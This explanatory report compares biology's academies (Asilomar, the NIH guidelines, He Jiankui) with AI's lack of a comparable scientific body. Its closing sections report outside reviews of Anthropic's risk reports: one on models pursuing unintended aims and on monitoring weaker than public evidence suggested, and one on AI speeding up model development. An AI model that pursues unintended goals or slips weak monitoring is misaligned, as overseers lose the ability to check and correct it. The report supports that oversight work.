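# Why artificial intelligence has no scientific body with the authority of biology's academies

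## How biology came to have a scientific convener

A scientific convener is a body that can bring a field's leading scientists together and issue conclusions in the field's name. Biology in the United States has had one for half a century in the National Academy of Sciences, a private society of elected scientists that advises the federal government. In July 1974 a committee of the Academy asked biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments in gene splicing, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, and they did. Seven months later the Academy brought leading researchers together to decide how the work could resume, and in 1976 the government issued safety rules that grew out of their recommendations. The scientists who gave the advice had no power to enforce it, and the officials who had that power became involved late. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) has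 no body with a comparable record.

### What an academy is

An academy is a self-governing body of elected scientists that advises government and the public. The U.S. Congress chartered the American one through *An Act to Incorporate the National Academy of Sciences*, which Abraham Lincoln signed on 3 March 1863. Congress named fifty founders, let them write their own rules and fill their own vacancies, and required them to "investigate, examine, experiment, and report upon any subject of science or art" whenever a government department asked. The government may cover the expenses of an inquiry but pays nothing for the service. The act gave the founders no power to command anyone, and a department may ignore a report it requested.

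Congress lifted the National Academy of Sciences' original cap of fifty members in 1870, according to the academy's account of its charter. The academy's *13 Frontiers of Science alumni elected to NAS membership* (2026) reports 2,705 active and 557 international members after that year's election. Engineering has had a sister academy since 1964 and medicine since 1970. The three work together as the National Academies, which the National Academies' *Purpose* describes as a private, nonprofit institution whose experts volunteer their time.

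Committees do most of the Academy's advisory work. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) describes the procedure of the time in its front matter. A governing board approved the project. The Academy chose committee members for their scholarly competence and considered the balance of disciplines, and a separate group of qualified people reviewed the draft before the Academy's president released it. Such a report has the Academy's reputation behind it but no other force. It can bind people only through an adoption channel, meaning a route by which advice becomes an obligation, such as a law, a journal's rules or the terms of a research grant.

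### From the first spliced genes to a request for a pause

Genes are stretches of DNA, the molecule that carries hereditary information. By the early 1970s biochemists had enzymes that cut DNA at specific sites and left ends that would join to other cut pieces, including pieces from an unrelated species. Biologists call the product recombinant DNA. To copy it, a researcher attaches it to a carrier such as a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria reproduce separately from their chromosome, and puts the carrier into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign genes along with its own. Much of the worry about this work arose because the standard laboratory bacterium was *E. coli*, other strains of which live in the human gut.

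Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, made one of the first such hybrids in 1972, using DNA from SV40, a monkey virus with tumour genes. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts what followed. Robert Pollack, a colleague at the Cold Spring Harbor laboratory, worried that the hybrid could endanger laboratory workers if it got into *E. coli*. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he shelved the work, though nobody had ordered him to. In January 1973 he organised a first conference on laboratory biohazards at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

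Meanwhile Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had built a plasmid with genes for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline and inserted it into *E. coli*, where it multiplied and the resistance genes worked. Boyer described the methods that summer at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids. The specialists there could see that DNA from any two organisms might now be combined fairly easily. They voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, and the two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, sent the letter and made it public. It asked the Academy for a study committee that would recommend "specific actions or guidelines" if these seemed appropriate, but did not call for a pause. The Academy's charter requires it to respond to requests from government departments, but this request came from the researchers themselves, who evidently thought of the Academy as the place to take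 such a problem.

Philip Handler, the Academy's president, turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. It included James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and the MIT biologist David Baltimore. The matter was urgent because, according to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the scientists then requesting plasmids planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up two years before. The historians Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, quote Baltimore's recollection that even simple scenarios on paper were "frightening enough" for the group to want certain experiments not done at all.

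The result was the document that biologists still call the Berg letter: Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which *Science* published on 26 July. Eleven scientists signed it. Cohen and Boyer were among them, so the people asking for restraint included the people with most to lose by it. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment:

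- Type 1: building new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those bacteria did not already have. This type also took in plasmids with new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics.
- Type 2: linking DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself, since bacteria might then spread it among people and perhaps raise the incidence of cancer.

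The signers asked only that researchers carefully weigh any plans for a third class of work, joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial carriers. They also called for an international meeting early the following year. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, to consider setting up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards, develop ways of keeping the new molecules from spreading, and write guidelines for researchers. They conceded that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that their advice would delay worthwhile science and perhaps, in some cases, prevent it.

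The signers wrote on behalf of the Assembly of Life Sciences, the Academy's division for biology, and with its endorsement. This gave them standing but no power to make anyone comply, in the United States or elsewhere. Many scientists protested, yet the National Library of Medicine describes the pause as "universally observed", and Grace (2015) reaches the same conclusion in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The letter provided for no inspections, so "universally" probably means that no violation came to light. Still, researchers in a fast and competitive field held back for seven months because a committee had asked them to.

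### The meeting at Asilomar

The international meeting took place at Asilomar in February 1975. The Academy sponsored it, with money from NIH and the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of research outside medicine. Berg chaired the organising committee, whose other members were Baltimore, Singer, Richard Roblin of Harvard and Sydney Brenner of Britain's Medical Research Council. About 150 people came, among them 52 scientists from 15 foreign countries, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. They had to decide whether to end the pause and, if so, how the work could continue safely.

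The participants concluded, over the opposition of a few prominent members, that most of the research should go ahead behind barriers proportionate to the estimated risk. Physical barriers included safety cabinets, filtered air, and laboratories at negative pressure so that air flows in and not out. Researchers could also use bacteria and carriers too weak to survive outside the laboratory, a biological barrier that Berg and colleagues considered the most significant contribution to limiting spread. The participants sorted experiments into four grades, from minimal to high risk, and matched each grade with precautions. Splicing genes between bacteria that already swap them in nature required little more than routine clinical laboratory precautions. The Type 2 experiments with animal viruses could resume, but only at the "moderate" grade and with weakened hosts.

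The participants kept a narrower pause in place, advising against any cloning of toxin genes or of DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, and against growing more than ten litres of culture that could make products harmful to people, animals or plants. They called all their gradings interim and expected to revise them.

The participants could not bind anyone either. The executive committee of the Assembly of Life Sciences approved their report on 20 May 1975. In it, the organisers urged scientists to treat the proposals as a guide until national bodies had written their own codes. In the United States this interval was very short. NIH had created its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee on 7 October 1974, less than three months after the Berg letter requested one. The committee first met in San Francisco immediately after Asilomar, and NIH accepted its proposal to use the conference's recommendations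 for the time being.

### How grant money made the advice binding

Turning the Asilomar recommendations into detailed rules took sixteen months. The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) describes the process. The advisory committee produced a draft at Woods Hole in July 1975 and received many critical letters, most of them complaining that it was too lax. A new subcommittee rewrote it. In December the full committee compared three versions and voted on them item by item. Donald Fredrickson, the new NIH director, then put the result before a public meeting in February 1976, with consultants on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. He did not have to do this because, as he recalled in *Recombinant DNA and Genetic Experimentation*, the director had long had authority to set guidelines for NIH-supported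 investigators without hearings or public comment.

Fredrickson released the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were often stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They prohibited some experiments and assigned every permitted one a level of physical containment, P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. P1 required ordinary good laboratory practice, while P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. At EK2, researchers had to use *E. coli* so weakened that, on average, one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

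Authority now rested on statute rather than on the standing of eminent biologists, because Fredrickson acted under the Public Health Service Act, which governs NIH's research. From that day the rules applied to NIH's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, about 25,000 in all (National Institutes of Health, 1976), though only some of them worked with recombinant DNA. He could only ask others to comply. He met industry representatives, said he hoped for voluntary adoption, and planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their containment procedures, which he thought could be "a powerful force for conformity" among scientists.

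Universities wanted NIH grants, so the conditions on those grants gave them their own reason to police their laboratories. A biologist who wanted NIH money for gene splicing had to state which containment levels the project needed. The university had to have a biohazards committee, which certified to NIH, and recertified each year, that it had approved the facilities, the procedures and the training of the staff. NIH's scientific reviewers then checked the classification of the experiment themselves. A scientist who already held a grant needed permission before starting to use the technique, and NIH planned to require existing projects to stop any work that did not comply with the guidelines.

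The National Institutes of Health later told researchers in a notice that even privately funded projects must follow the guidelines at any organisation with NIH support for this kind of research. Safety staff at the University of Oregon teach their scientists that the guidelines, despite the name, are a "term and condition" of NIH funding, which can be suspended or terminated for non-compliance. A biologist who ignored them would therefore put colleagues' grants at risk too. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes compliance to both a sense of professional obligation and the fear of losing NIH money. It is hard to say how much each contributed, but only the threat to funding could be used against someone who disagreed with the guidelines.

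Other federal agencies adopted NIH's guidelines. According to Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, a committee of all the federal agencies concerned agreed to adopt them and require them of the researchers they funded. The National Science Foundation's *Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* contains the same requirement for its own grantees. Most companies complied voluntarily. Congress considered several bills and passed none, although several states and cities adopted their own ordinances. Fredrickson preferred guidelines because an agency can revise them much faster than regulations, and NIH relaxed them repeatedly from 1978 on as experience suggested that the early fears had been too great. In 1981 Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The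 advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for another plan, which kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The National Academies, in *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026), still call the guidelines the backbone of US biosafety oversight.

The academies continued to act as biology's convener. In 2005, they issued guidelines for research on human embryonic stem cells. Starting in 2015, they hosted international summits on human gene editing with academies from other countries.

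AI researchers have also been asked to pause, most famously in a 2023 open letter that drew more than 30,000 signatures, including Elon Musk's. Development appeared to speed up afterwards, according to the Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*, and Musk started an AI company. Eleven biologists, with the Academy's endorsement, stopped a line of research worldwide for seven months, and no request for a pause in AI has had a comparable effect.

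## What scientific authority consists of, tested on biology's own record

Many biologists protested the 1974 pause but observed it anyway. Scientists seldom have that much influence over anyone, even one another. Their authority is usually epistemic, meaning that people believe them because they seem to know. People can believe scientists without following their advice, and biology's record since 1974 includes several cases in which they did not follow it.

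### Being believed and being obeyed

A doctor has epistemic authority over a patient who accepts her diagnosis, but the patient may still refuse the operation. A court has what philosophers call practical authority, because its orders bind even people who think them mistaken. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz traced the difference to the kind of reason each gives. An expert's word is evidence, which a listener weighs with other evidence and can drop if something better turns up. A binding order replaces some of the considerations the person would otherwise have weighed. Raz gives the example of two people who agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. If either could reopen the dispute whenever the decision seemed wrong, arbitration would be pointless.

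Raz also thought that knowledge could help to justify a right to command. In his view, an authority is legitimate if people better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying it than by relying on their own judgment. A biologist can know how likely a microbe is to escape without knowing how much risk the neighbours ought to bear, though it is easy to see how experts come to think that they should decide as well as advise. The public can also trust what experts say without accepting their right to decide. A contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *Forum* (2025) lists trust in expert claims separately from acceptance of scientists' authority "to steer public policy".

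Paul Berg's committee, which fellow specialists had asked for, seems to have had a little practical authority for seven months, and only because researchers went along with it. Biologists who stopped their experiments in 1974 because they found the committee's warning convincing were responding to evidence, but any who found it weak and stopped anyway were deferring to the committee, much as the parties to an arbitration defer to the arbitrator.

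Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) explains the next step using speech act theory, the study of what people do by speaking. A promise binds only the person who makes it, whereas a declaration, such as "the meeting is adjourned", also changes things for others if the speaker holds the right office. The scientists at Asilomar in effect promised to work behind certain barriers. NIH held the right office, and in 1976 it turned their promise into a declaration that bound everyone it funded.

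### Four conditions for setting norms

For a scientific body to set norms that people follow, four things have to be in place:

- Credibility: people see the body as competent and free of outside pressure.
- Legitimacy: people accept that the body is entitled to speak, because the process was fair and the right people took part.
- Access: the body can see the facts that it has to judge.
- An adoption channel: some route, such as the terms of a grant, makes the advice binding.

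The first two come from *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a study by David Cash and colleagues of how science reaches decision-makers. They concluded that people act on scientific information when they find it credible, legitimate and salient, meaning relevant to their decision. Salience matters less here, since hardly anyone in the cases below doubted that the advice was relevant. Cash and colleagues also warned that raising one quality can lower another. Excluding non-specialists from a meeting, for example, makes it more credible but may make it less legitimate.

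Two studies of American science advice explain why neither quality is secure. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff examined the scientific committees that advise US regulators and found that advisers and officials negotiate where science ends and policy begins. In *Science on Stage* (2000), Stephen Hilgartner studied the National Academy of Sciences through its disputed reports on diet and health, and compared its work to theatre. Committees argue in private and then present a united position to the public, so their credibility depends partly on keeping those arguments hidden.

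The adoption channel comes mainly from the political scientist Peter Haas, who wrote in 1992 about "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and policy aims. Haas argued that their influence lasts when members gain a foothold in government departments and international agencies. This report adds access because the comparison with AI requires it. None of these scholars proposes the fourfold list, which is a working tool for comparing cases rather than an established theory.

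### Weak points that few people saw in 1975

The biologists' great advantage was access, because they judged experiments they did themselves and did not have to ask a company for data. Clark (2025) notes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that only a handful of laboratories in the world could then do these experiments. Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan biologist, says in Connecticut Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the number of people involved was "very tiny", so one could more or less keep things under control.

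Even so, they missed the secret biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union had recently begun. According to Cobb's *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), the members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. The participants did not discuss such weapons, which a new treaty had apparently dealt with. Cobb's *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (2025) counts the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, among several that raise doubts about how representative the meeting was, even of biology.

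A patent application could have ruined the meeting's credibility. It covered the gene-splicing technique and named as inventors Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the Berg letter. Their universities had filed it in 1974 without telling the other organisers, and Berg was horrified to learn of it a few weeks before the meeting. Cobb points out that if the news had come out, the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich quick. The application stayed hidden from the audience, or backstage in Hilgartner's terms.

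The participants also acted partly out of self-interest. Lawyers at the meeting warned that if the scientists did not take the lead, less sympathetic people would. *Trust in Science*, an article on the later debate over gene editing, quotes Berg's recollection that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". This does not make their safety rules bad, but it does mean the biologists had an interest in settling the question before anyone else could, and the residents of one city noticed.

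Like the US academy, the European Molecular Biology Organization acted as a convener. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes it as a key actor in writing guidelines on both sides of the ocean.

### Cambridge, 1976: citizens claim the decision

Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for gene splicing at P3, the second-highest level of physical containment. Its notice of a public meeting ran in the classified section of a local newspaper and did not mention recombinant DNA. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the plan became a public fight. Several Harvard biologists objected on safety grounds. Some were close to Science for the People, a left-wing group that had told the Asilomar participants in an open letter that such decisions "cannot be made without public participation". A cover story, "Biohazards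 at Harvard", then reached Alfred Vellucci, the city's mayor, who had long picked fights with the university.

Vellucci held a hearing in June 1976, on the evening of the day federal officials released the NIH guidelines. Aidinoff and Kaiser record that he opened it by saying, "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake." Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* describes a protest sign in the packed room that read "No recombination without representation!" Vellucci asked why the experiments belonged in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. He also asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the laboratory were in his own town, and the dean conceded that he would sympathise with the mayor.

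The city council imposed a three-month moratorium on all recombinant DNA work and appointed a review board whose members included clerical workers, physicians, neighbourhood leaders and a sociologist. The board met in public twice a week through the autumn to hear Harvard and MIT researchers explain their plans and rival experts debate safety measures. In January 1977 it recommended allowing the research under conditions stricter than NIH's, and the council adopted them unanimously the next month. The city banned P4 work and set up its own biohazards committee, with regular laboratory inspections. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, complained to MIT's provost that the ordinance forbade research that was "legal by NIH" standards, and wrote that "we need to be cloning now."

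The board accepted that molecular biologists understood their field, and it made the NIH guidelines the minimum that every laboratory had to meet. But its members denied that weighing the risks and benefits was a job for "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". The scientists had credibility in Cambridge but lacked legitimacy. The council had little technical knowledge, but it had a public process and the legal power to close a laboratory. In a later case about toxic chemicals, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that local health authorities could set such prohibitions without giving reasons, which is a very pure form of practical authority.

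Other cities, among them Ann Arbor, Princeton and Berkeley, held similar debates. Aidinoff and Kaiser find none where citizens simply adopted the Asilomar recommendations.

### Companies beyond the reach of grants

NIH could attach conditions only to its own money, which companies did not need. This gap grew quickly because commercial work soon accounted for at least 95 per cent of recombinant DNA use, by Scheffler's figures. Some firms looked for places with few rules. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly out of concern about public demands for regulation elsewhere. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and a founder of Biogen, took crucial cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory because he feared that the rules in Cambridge, Massachusetts, would delay him.

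Around Boston, however, firms came to want regulation. Biogen's scientific advisers insisted on being near Harvard and MIT, and an executive reasoned that in Cambridge the battle "has been fought", while neighbouring towns were still unpredictable. When the company approached the city in 1980, officials discovered that they had accidentally repealed their ordinance two years earlier. Biogen helped them write a new one. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, and resisted only a full annual review of its permit, because losing the permit could have wasted an investment of millions of dollars. The Genetics Institute, another young firm, tried Somerville and then Boston, met crowds of worried residents in both, and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

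By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA. Safety rules derived from Asilomar came to bind private companies there because towns had public health powers and the companies needed a stable place to build, neither of which the Academy had arranged. Without a state or city rule, a company that ignored the guidelines risked little besides its reputation.

### He Jiankui and the uses of an academy report

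In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos, using CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Changes made so early can be inherited, and scientists had debated for years whether anyone should make them.

The academies had already spoken twice. In 2015 the organisers of a summit convened by the American, British and Chinese academies declared it "irresponsible" to try heritable editing in patients before researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. Their closing statement, published by the National Academies as *On Human Gene Editing*, also acknowledged that each nation "ultimately has the authority to regulate". In February 2017 a 22-member committee of the US National Academies went into more detail. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review of such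 statements, summarises the committee's conclusion as being that heritable editing was impermissible for now but possibly justifiable later for certain medical purposes. Cohen (2019), in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*, quotes the committee as saying that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which were "necessarily vague" because societies would interpret them differently. The committee did not ask for an international ban.

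He Jiankui used that wording to support his plan to create gene-edited babies. In January 2017 he had told a meeting in California that doing so before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". On 7 March, about three weeks after the committee reported, he applied to a Shenzhen hospital for ethical approval. MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?* reports that he told the hospital's reviewers that the US academies had "for the first time" approved editing human embryos to treat serious disease. The academies do not license experiments and had not approved any, and their committee had cautioned that heritable editing "is not ready to be tried in humans". After the births he told a summit in Hong Kong that he had followed the committee's guidelines.

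He had not met the committee's criteria. The committee required a compelling medical need, and the embryos had none. Their fathers had HIV, but a standard laboratory procedure removes the virus from sperm, and the edit was meant only to protect the children from infection later in life. The committee also required reliable oversight, but Chinese investigators concluded that he had forged documents and evaded supervision, though they published no proof. He also obtained the parents' consent himself, which ethicists advise against because people find it hard to refuse the scientist in charge. "He broke all the rules," Richard Hynes, the committee's co-chair, says in SP Foundation's *For rules on creating ‘CRISPR babies’ from edited embryos* (2019). Yet Victor Dzau, president of the National Academy of Medicine, admitted that the next set of criteria would have to be clearer, and Robin Lovell-Badge,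 a committee member, said that some members had already discussed the need for more detailed guidelines.

The academies had enough credibility for a scientist on another continent to invoke their name before an ethics board, but they had no adoption channel in Shenzhen, where the money was Chinese and the relevant regulations were unclear. They also had no dependable access to the facts. A publicist who worked for He Jiankui counted about sixty outsiders who knew or suspected what he was doing, and Cohen reports that they included a Nobel laureate and people who had written the 2017 report. Some of them tried to dissuade him, evidently without success, and no academy had a procedure for receiving such a warning. The penalties came from China, where the authorities found that he had broken the law and his university dismissed him.

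Baltimore, who chaired the Hong Kong summit, told the audience that there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". In *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, he and Lovell-Badge later made a modest case for such statements. They recalled that the 2015 text had given the organisers a standard by which to condemn the experiment at once. They knew of no further attempts at the time of writing, but were "reluctant to credit the summit statements for this restraint".

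### The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, held an invitation-only AI conference at Asilomar, where biologists had held theirs. Leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs attended, along with economists, lawyers and philosophers. They produced 23 principles on research, ethics and longer-term issues, which thousands of people and organisations have since signed.

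Blue and Hogan (2024) argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that the organisers copied the faults of the 1975 meeting by having a small group of invited experts decide which questions mattered and present the public with the answers. This time, they say, the arrangement also strengthened industry's control over AI governance and promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a central concern today. They find many of the principles too vague to apply. For example, one calls for a "healthy exchange" between AI researchers and policy-makers, and they ask what would count as healthy.

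Their complaint about longtermism will persuade only readers who already dislike it. Their point about vagueness is stronger and can be taken further. The biologists of 1975 gave NIH precautions that an official could write into a grant and a university committee could check. The AI principles call for healthy exchanges, which nobody can check by inspecting a laboratory. The organisers copied the setting and guest list of 1975, but they had no equivalent of NIH to enforce what the meeting agreed. No funder had asked for the principles, and the companies whose staff attended did not depend on public grants.

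Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, judges the AI researchers less harshly. She treats the conference as one of many efforts by people in the field to shape its norms, including open letters, new research centres and contributions to national AI strategies, and warns against judging self-governance by a single famous meeting. That is fair, but when influence is spread so widely, no one can speak for the field.

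Biologists have recently had a similar difficulty. In February 2025, some 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference there. They published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only a tenth of the participants. Making Science Public observes that signing an entreaty doesn't commit anyone to act, so regulators have no commitment to turn into a rule.

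### Hurlbut's case against the model, and a reply

In *Taking responsibility*, J. Benjamin Hurlbut (2025), a bioethicist at Arizona State University, argues that the lasting legacy of the 1975 Asilomar conference is its approach to self-regulation, in which scientists govern themselves and expect public trust in return. He starts with the agenda, which the organisers limited to laboratory safety, leaving out biological warfare and human genetic engineering. This made containment experts the natural people to solve the problem, while everyone else could only react, usually after the technology had arrived. In Blue and Hogan's summary, his earlier work objects on democratic grounds that the public's idea of the common good should shape a technology, and that the people who stand to profit from it should not be the only ones to decide. Hurlbut believes that self-regulation wins acquiescence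 in the short run but has ultimately bred distrust.

Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University who helped organise the 2025 meeting, is more detached. He calls Asilomar a "mythical sort of event" and, Clark reports, distinguishes three rival accounts of it: a model of ethical responsibility, a needless disruption of good science, and an elitist attempt to escape regulation. The first account remains popular among people close to the Academy. Jamieson, Mazza and Kearney, in *Overview and Context*, the introduction to a book from retreats on AI that the Academy co-hosted, write that the conference "confirmed the importance of transparency and self-regulation". Crediting it with transparency is odd, given that a patent went undisclosed.

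Berg gave the best defence of the narrow agenda when he attributed the meeting's success to its focus on plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. The contrast with 2025 supports him, since a much broader and more diverse group found no common position. The results of Berg's meeting also lasted, and Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder*, which excerpts an article by Cobb, notes their influence on safety rules worldwide.

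Another reply is that self-regulation of gene splicing soon gave way to federal and city rules. Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi show in *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2021) that in the 1980s NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee began publicly reviewing proposals to put DNA into human patients, and also commented on heritable changes. So a public body did eventually take up a subject the organisers had left out, although NIH abolished the committee in 2019, just after the affair in Shenzhen.

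The claim about distrust is the hardest to assess. Cambridge offers some support, because opposition faded after citizens took part. When Biogen applied to expand in 1982, no residents came to object. But by then the company was also promising jobs and tax revenue, which had won over even Vellucci. And people distrust scientists for many reasons that have nothing to do with 1975. A report on a December 2025 meeting at the Institute for Advanced Study, for example, mentions the pandemic and describes scientific authority as fracturing "differently across various publics". Hurlbut's objection to Asilomar as a model for other fields has stronger support. Even participants in a follow-up meeting in 2000, including many of the original organisers, agreed that the old format no longer suited biology, because opinion had polarised and commercial interests had grown.

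### How much authority the academies had

Biology's academies had considerable authority over a small profession, on a technical question, when its members were worried themselves. The pause covered only a few kinds of experiment and came before there was an industry to resist it. Most of the laboratories concerned depended on one agency, which was willing to turn the advice into rules. Beyond those laboratories, the academies had to rely on city councils, other governments and the goodwill of companies, and in He Jiankui's case that help came too late.

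On that record, biology never had a body that the whole field obeyed, so the lack of one does not set AI apart. In 1975 biologists did have a respected academy that could bring together nearly everyone who mattered, participants who knew the experiments at first hand, and a funder prepared to act on specific recommendations within months.

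## Expertise and computing power held by companies

The biologists at Asilomar could judge gene splicing because they did it themselves, mostly in university laboratories. University researchers are rarely in that position with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, control the computers they run on and employ many of the people who understand them best. One explanation for AI's lack of a scientific convener starts from that fact. As an argument it goes like this:

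- To judge the risks of frontier AI, scientists have to work with frontier models and know how the developers trained them.
- Only a few companies have the models and the knowledge.
- Scientists elsewhere therefore lack access, except on terms that a company sets.
- Scientists inside the companies have access, but they depend on their employers for pay, shares and permission to publish, so they lack independence.

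On this view nobody has access and credibility at the same time, and a scientific body needs both before a field will follow it.

### Where the models, machines and graduates are

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* attributes nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024 to industry, up from 60 per cent the year before. "Notable" is a loose category that includes many models far from the frontier. Among the largest models alone, industry's share rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021, according to *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. University groups can still build small models that other researchers find important, but they cannot build the largest ones.

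The main obstacle is the computing power needed to train and run models. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), estimated that the share of the world's AI supercomputer performance owned by companies rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. Their data covered at most a fifth of world capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the increase is hardly in doubt.

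New AI PhDs are also increasingly joining companies rather than universities. In 2011, North American universities and companies each hired about 40 per cent of them, according to Stanford's 2024 AI Index. By 2022, companies hired 71 per cent and universities 20 per cent. Senior academics move too. Dawn Song, for many years a professor at Berkeley, signed an open letter in 2026 as a vice president at Meta.

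Companies also publish less than they once did. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, withheld the size, training data and compute of its GPT-4 model in its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives similar reasons in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying that some of what it knows could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. The average score in the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which university researchers rate developers' openness out of 100, fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the researchers had also revised the questions.

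Anyone with a subscription can still test a released model. Some developers also publish open-weight models, which universities can download and examine internally. The best of these trail the leading closed models by some months, so they are good enough for a great deal of science but less useful for warning about what companies are about to build.

Testing a product also reveals little about how its developer behaves. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, between May 2025 and April 2026 Anthropic's platforms for collecting human feedback ran without the filters that should stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. No experiment on the public version of Claude would have uncovered the lapse. Outsiders learned of it because Anthropic disclosed it in a risk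 report in August 2026.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. In 2026 it saw more of a leading company's internal data than outside scientists normally do, so its reviews are good evidence of how much access outsiders can get when a company controls that access.

Anthropic publishes periodic reports on the risks of its own models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on the automation of research. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but not the reasoning behind it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and, in summarising it, had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the company based on the report alone. It agreed because other evidence, including its own tests,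 had since indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields.

The next review, in October, was Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It covered misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend, and relied solely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic had correctly rated the risk as low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version persuaded them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

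Meanwhile, other METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI had begun to speed up the company's own research. This matters because models that help to build better models could improve faster than anyone can check them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed some fifteen employees and examined internal figures on test scores, compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for its analysis. The data included scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither requested nor received access to those models.

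METR's main calculation used an index that combines many standard tests. It compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved on this index since October 2025 with how fast they had improved between March 2024 and October 2025. The ratio was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, or roughly two years of progress at the old rate in a single year. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR settled on "around twice" and said that it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

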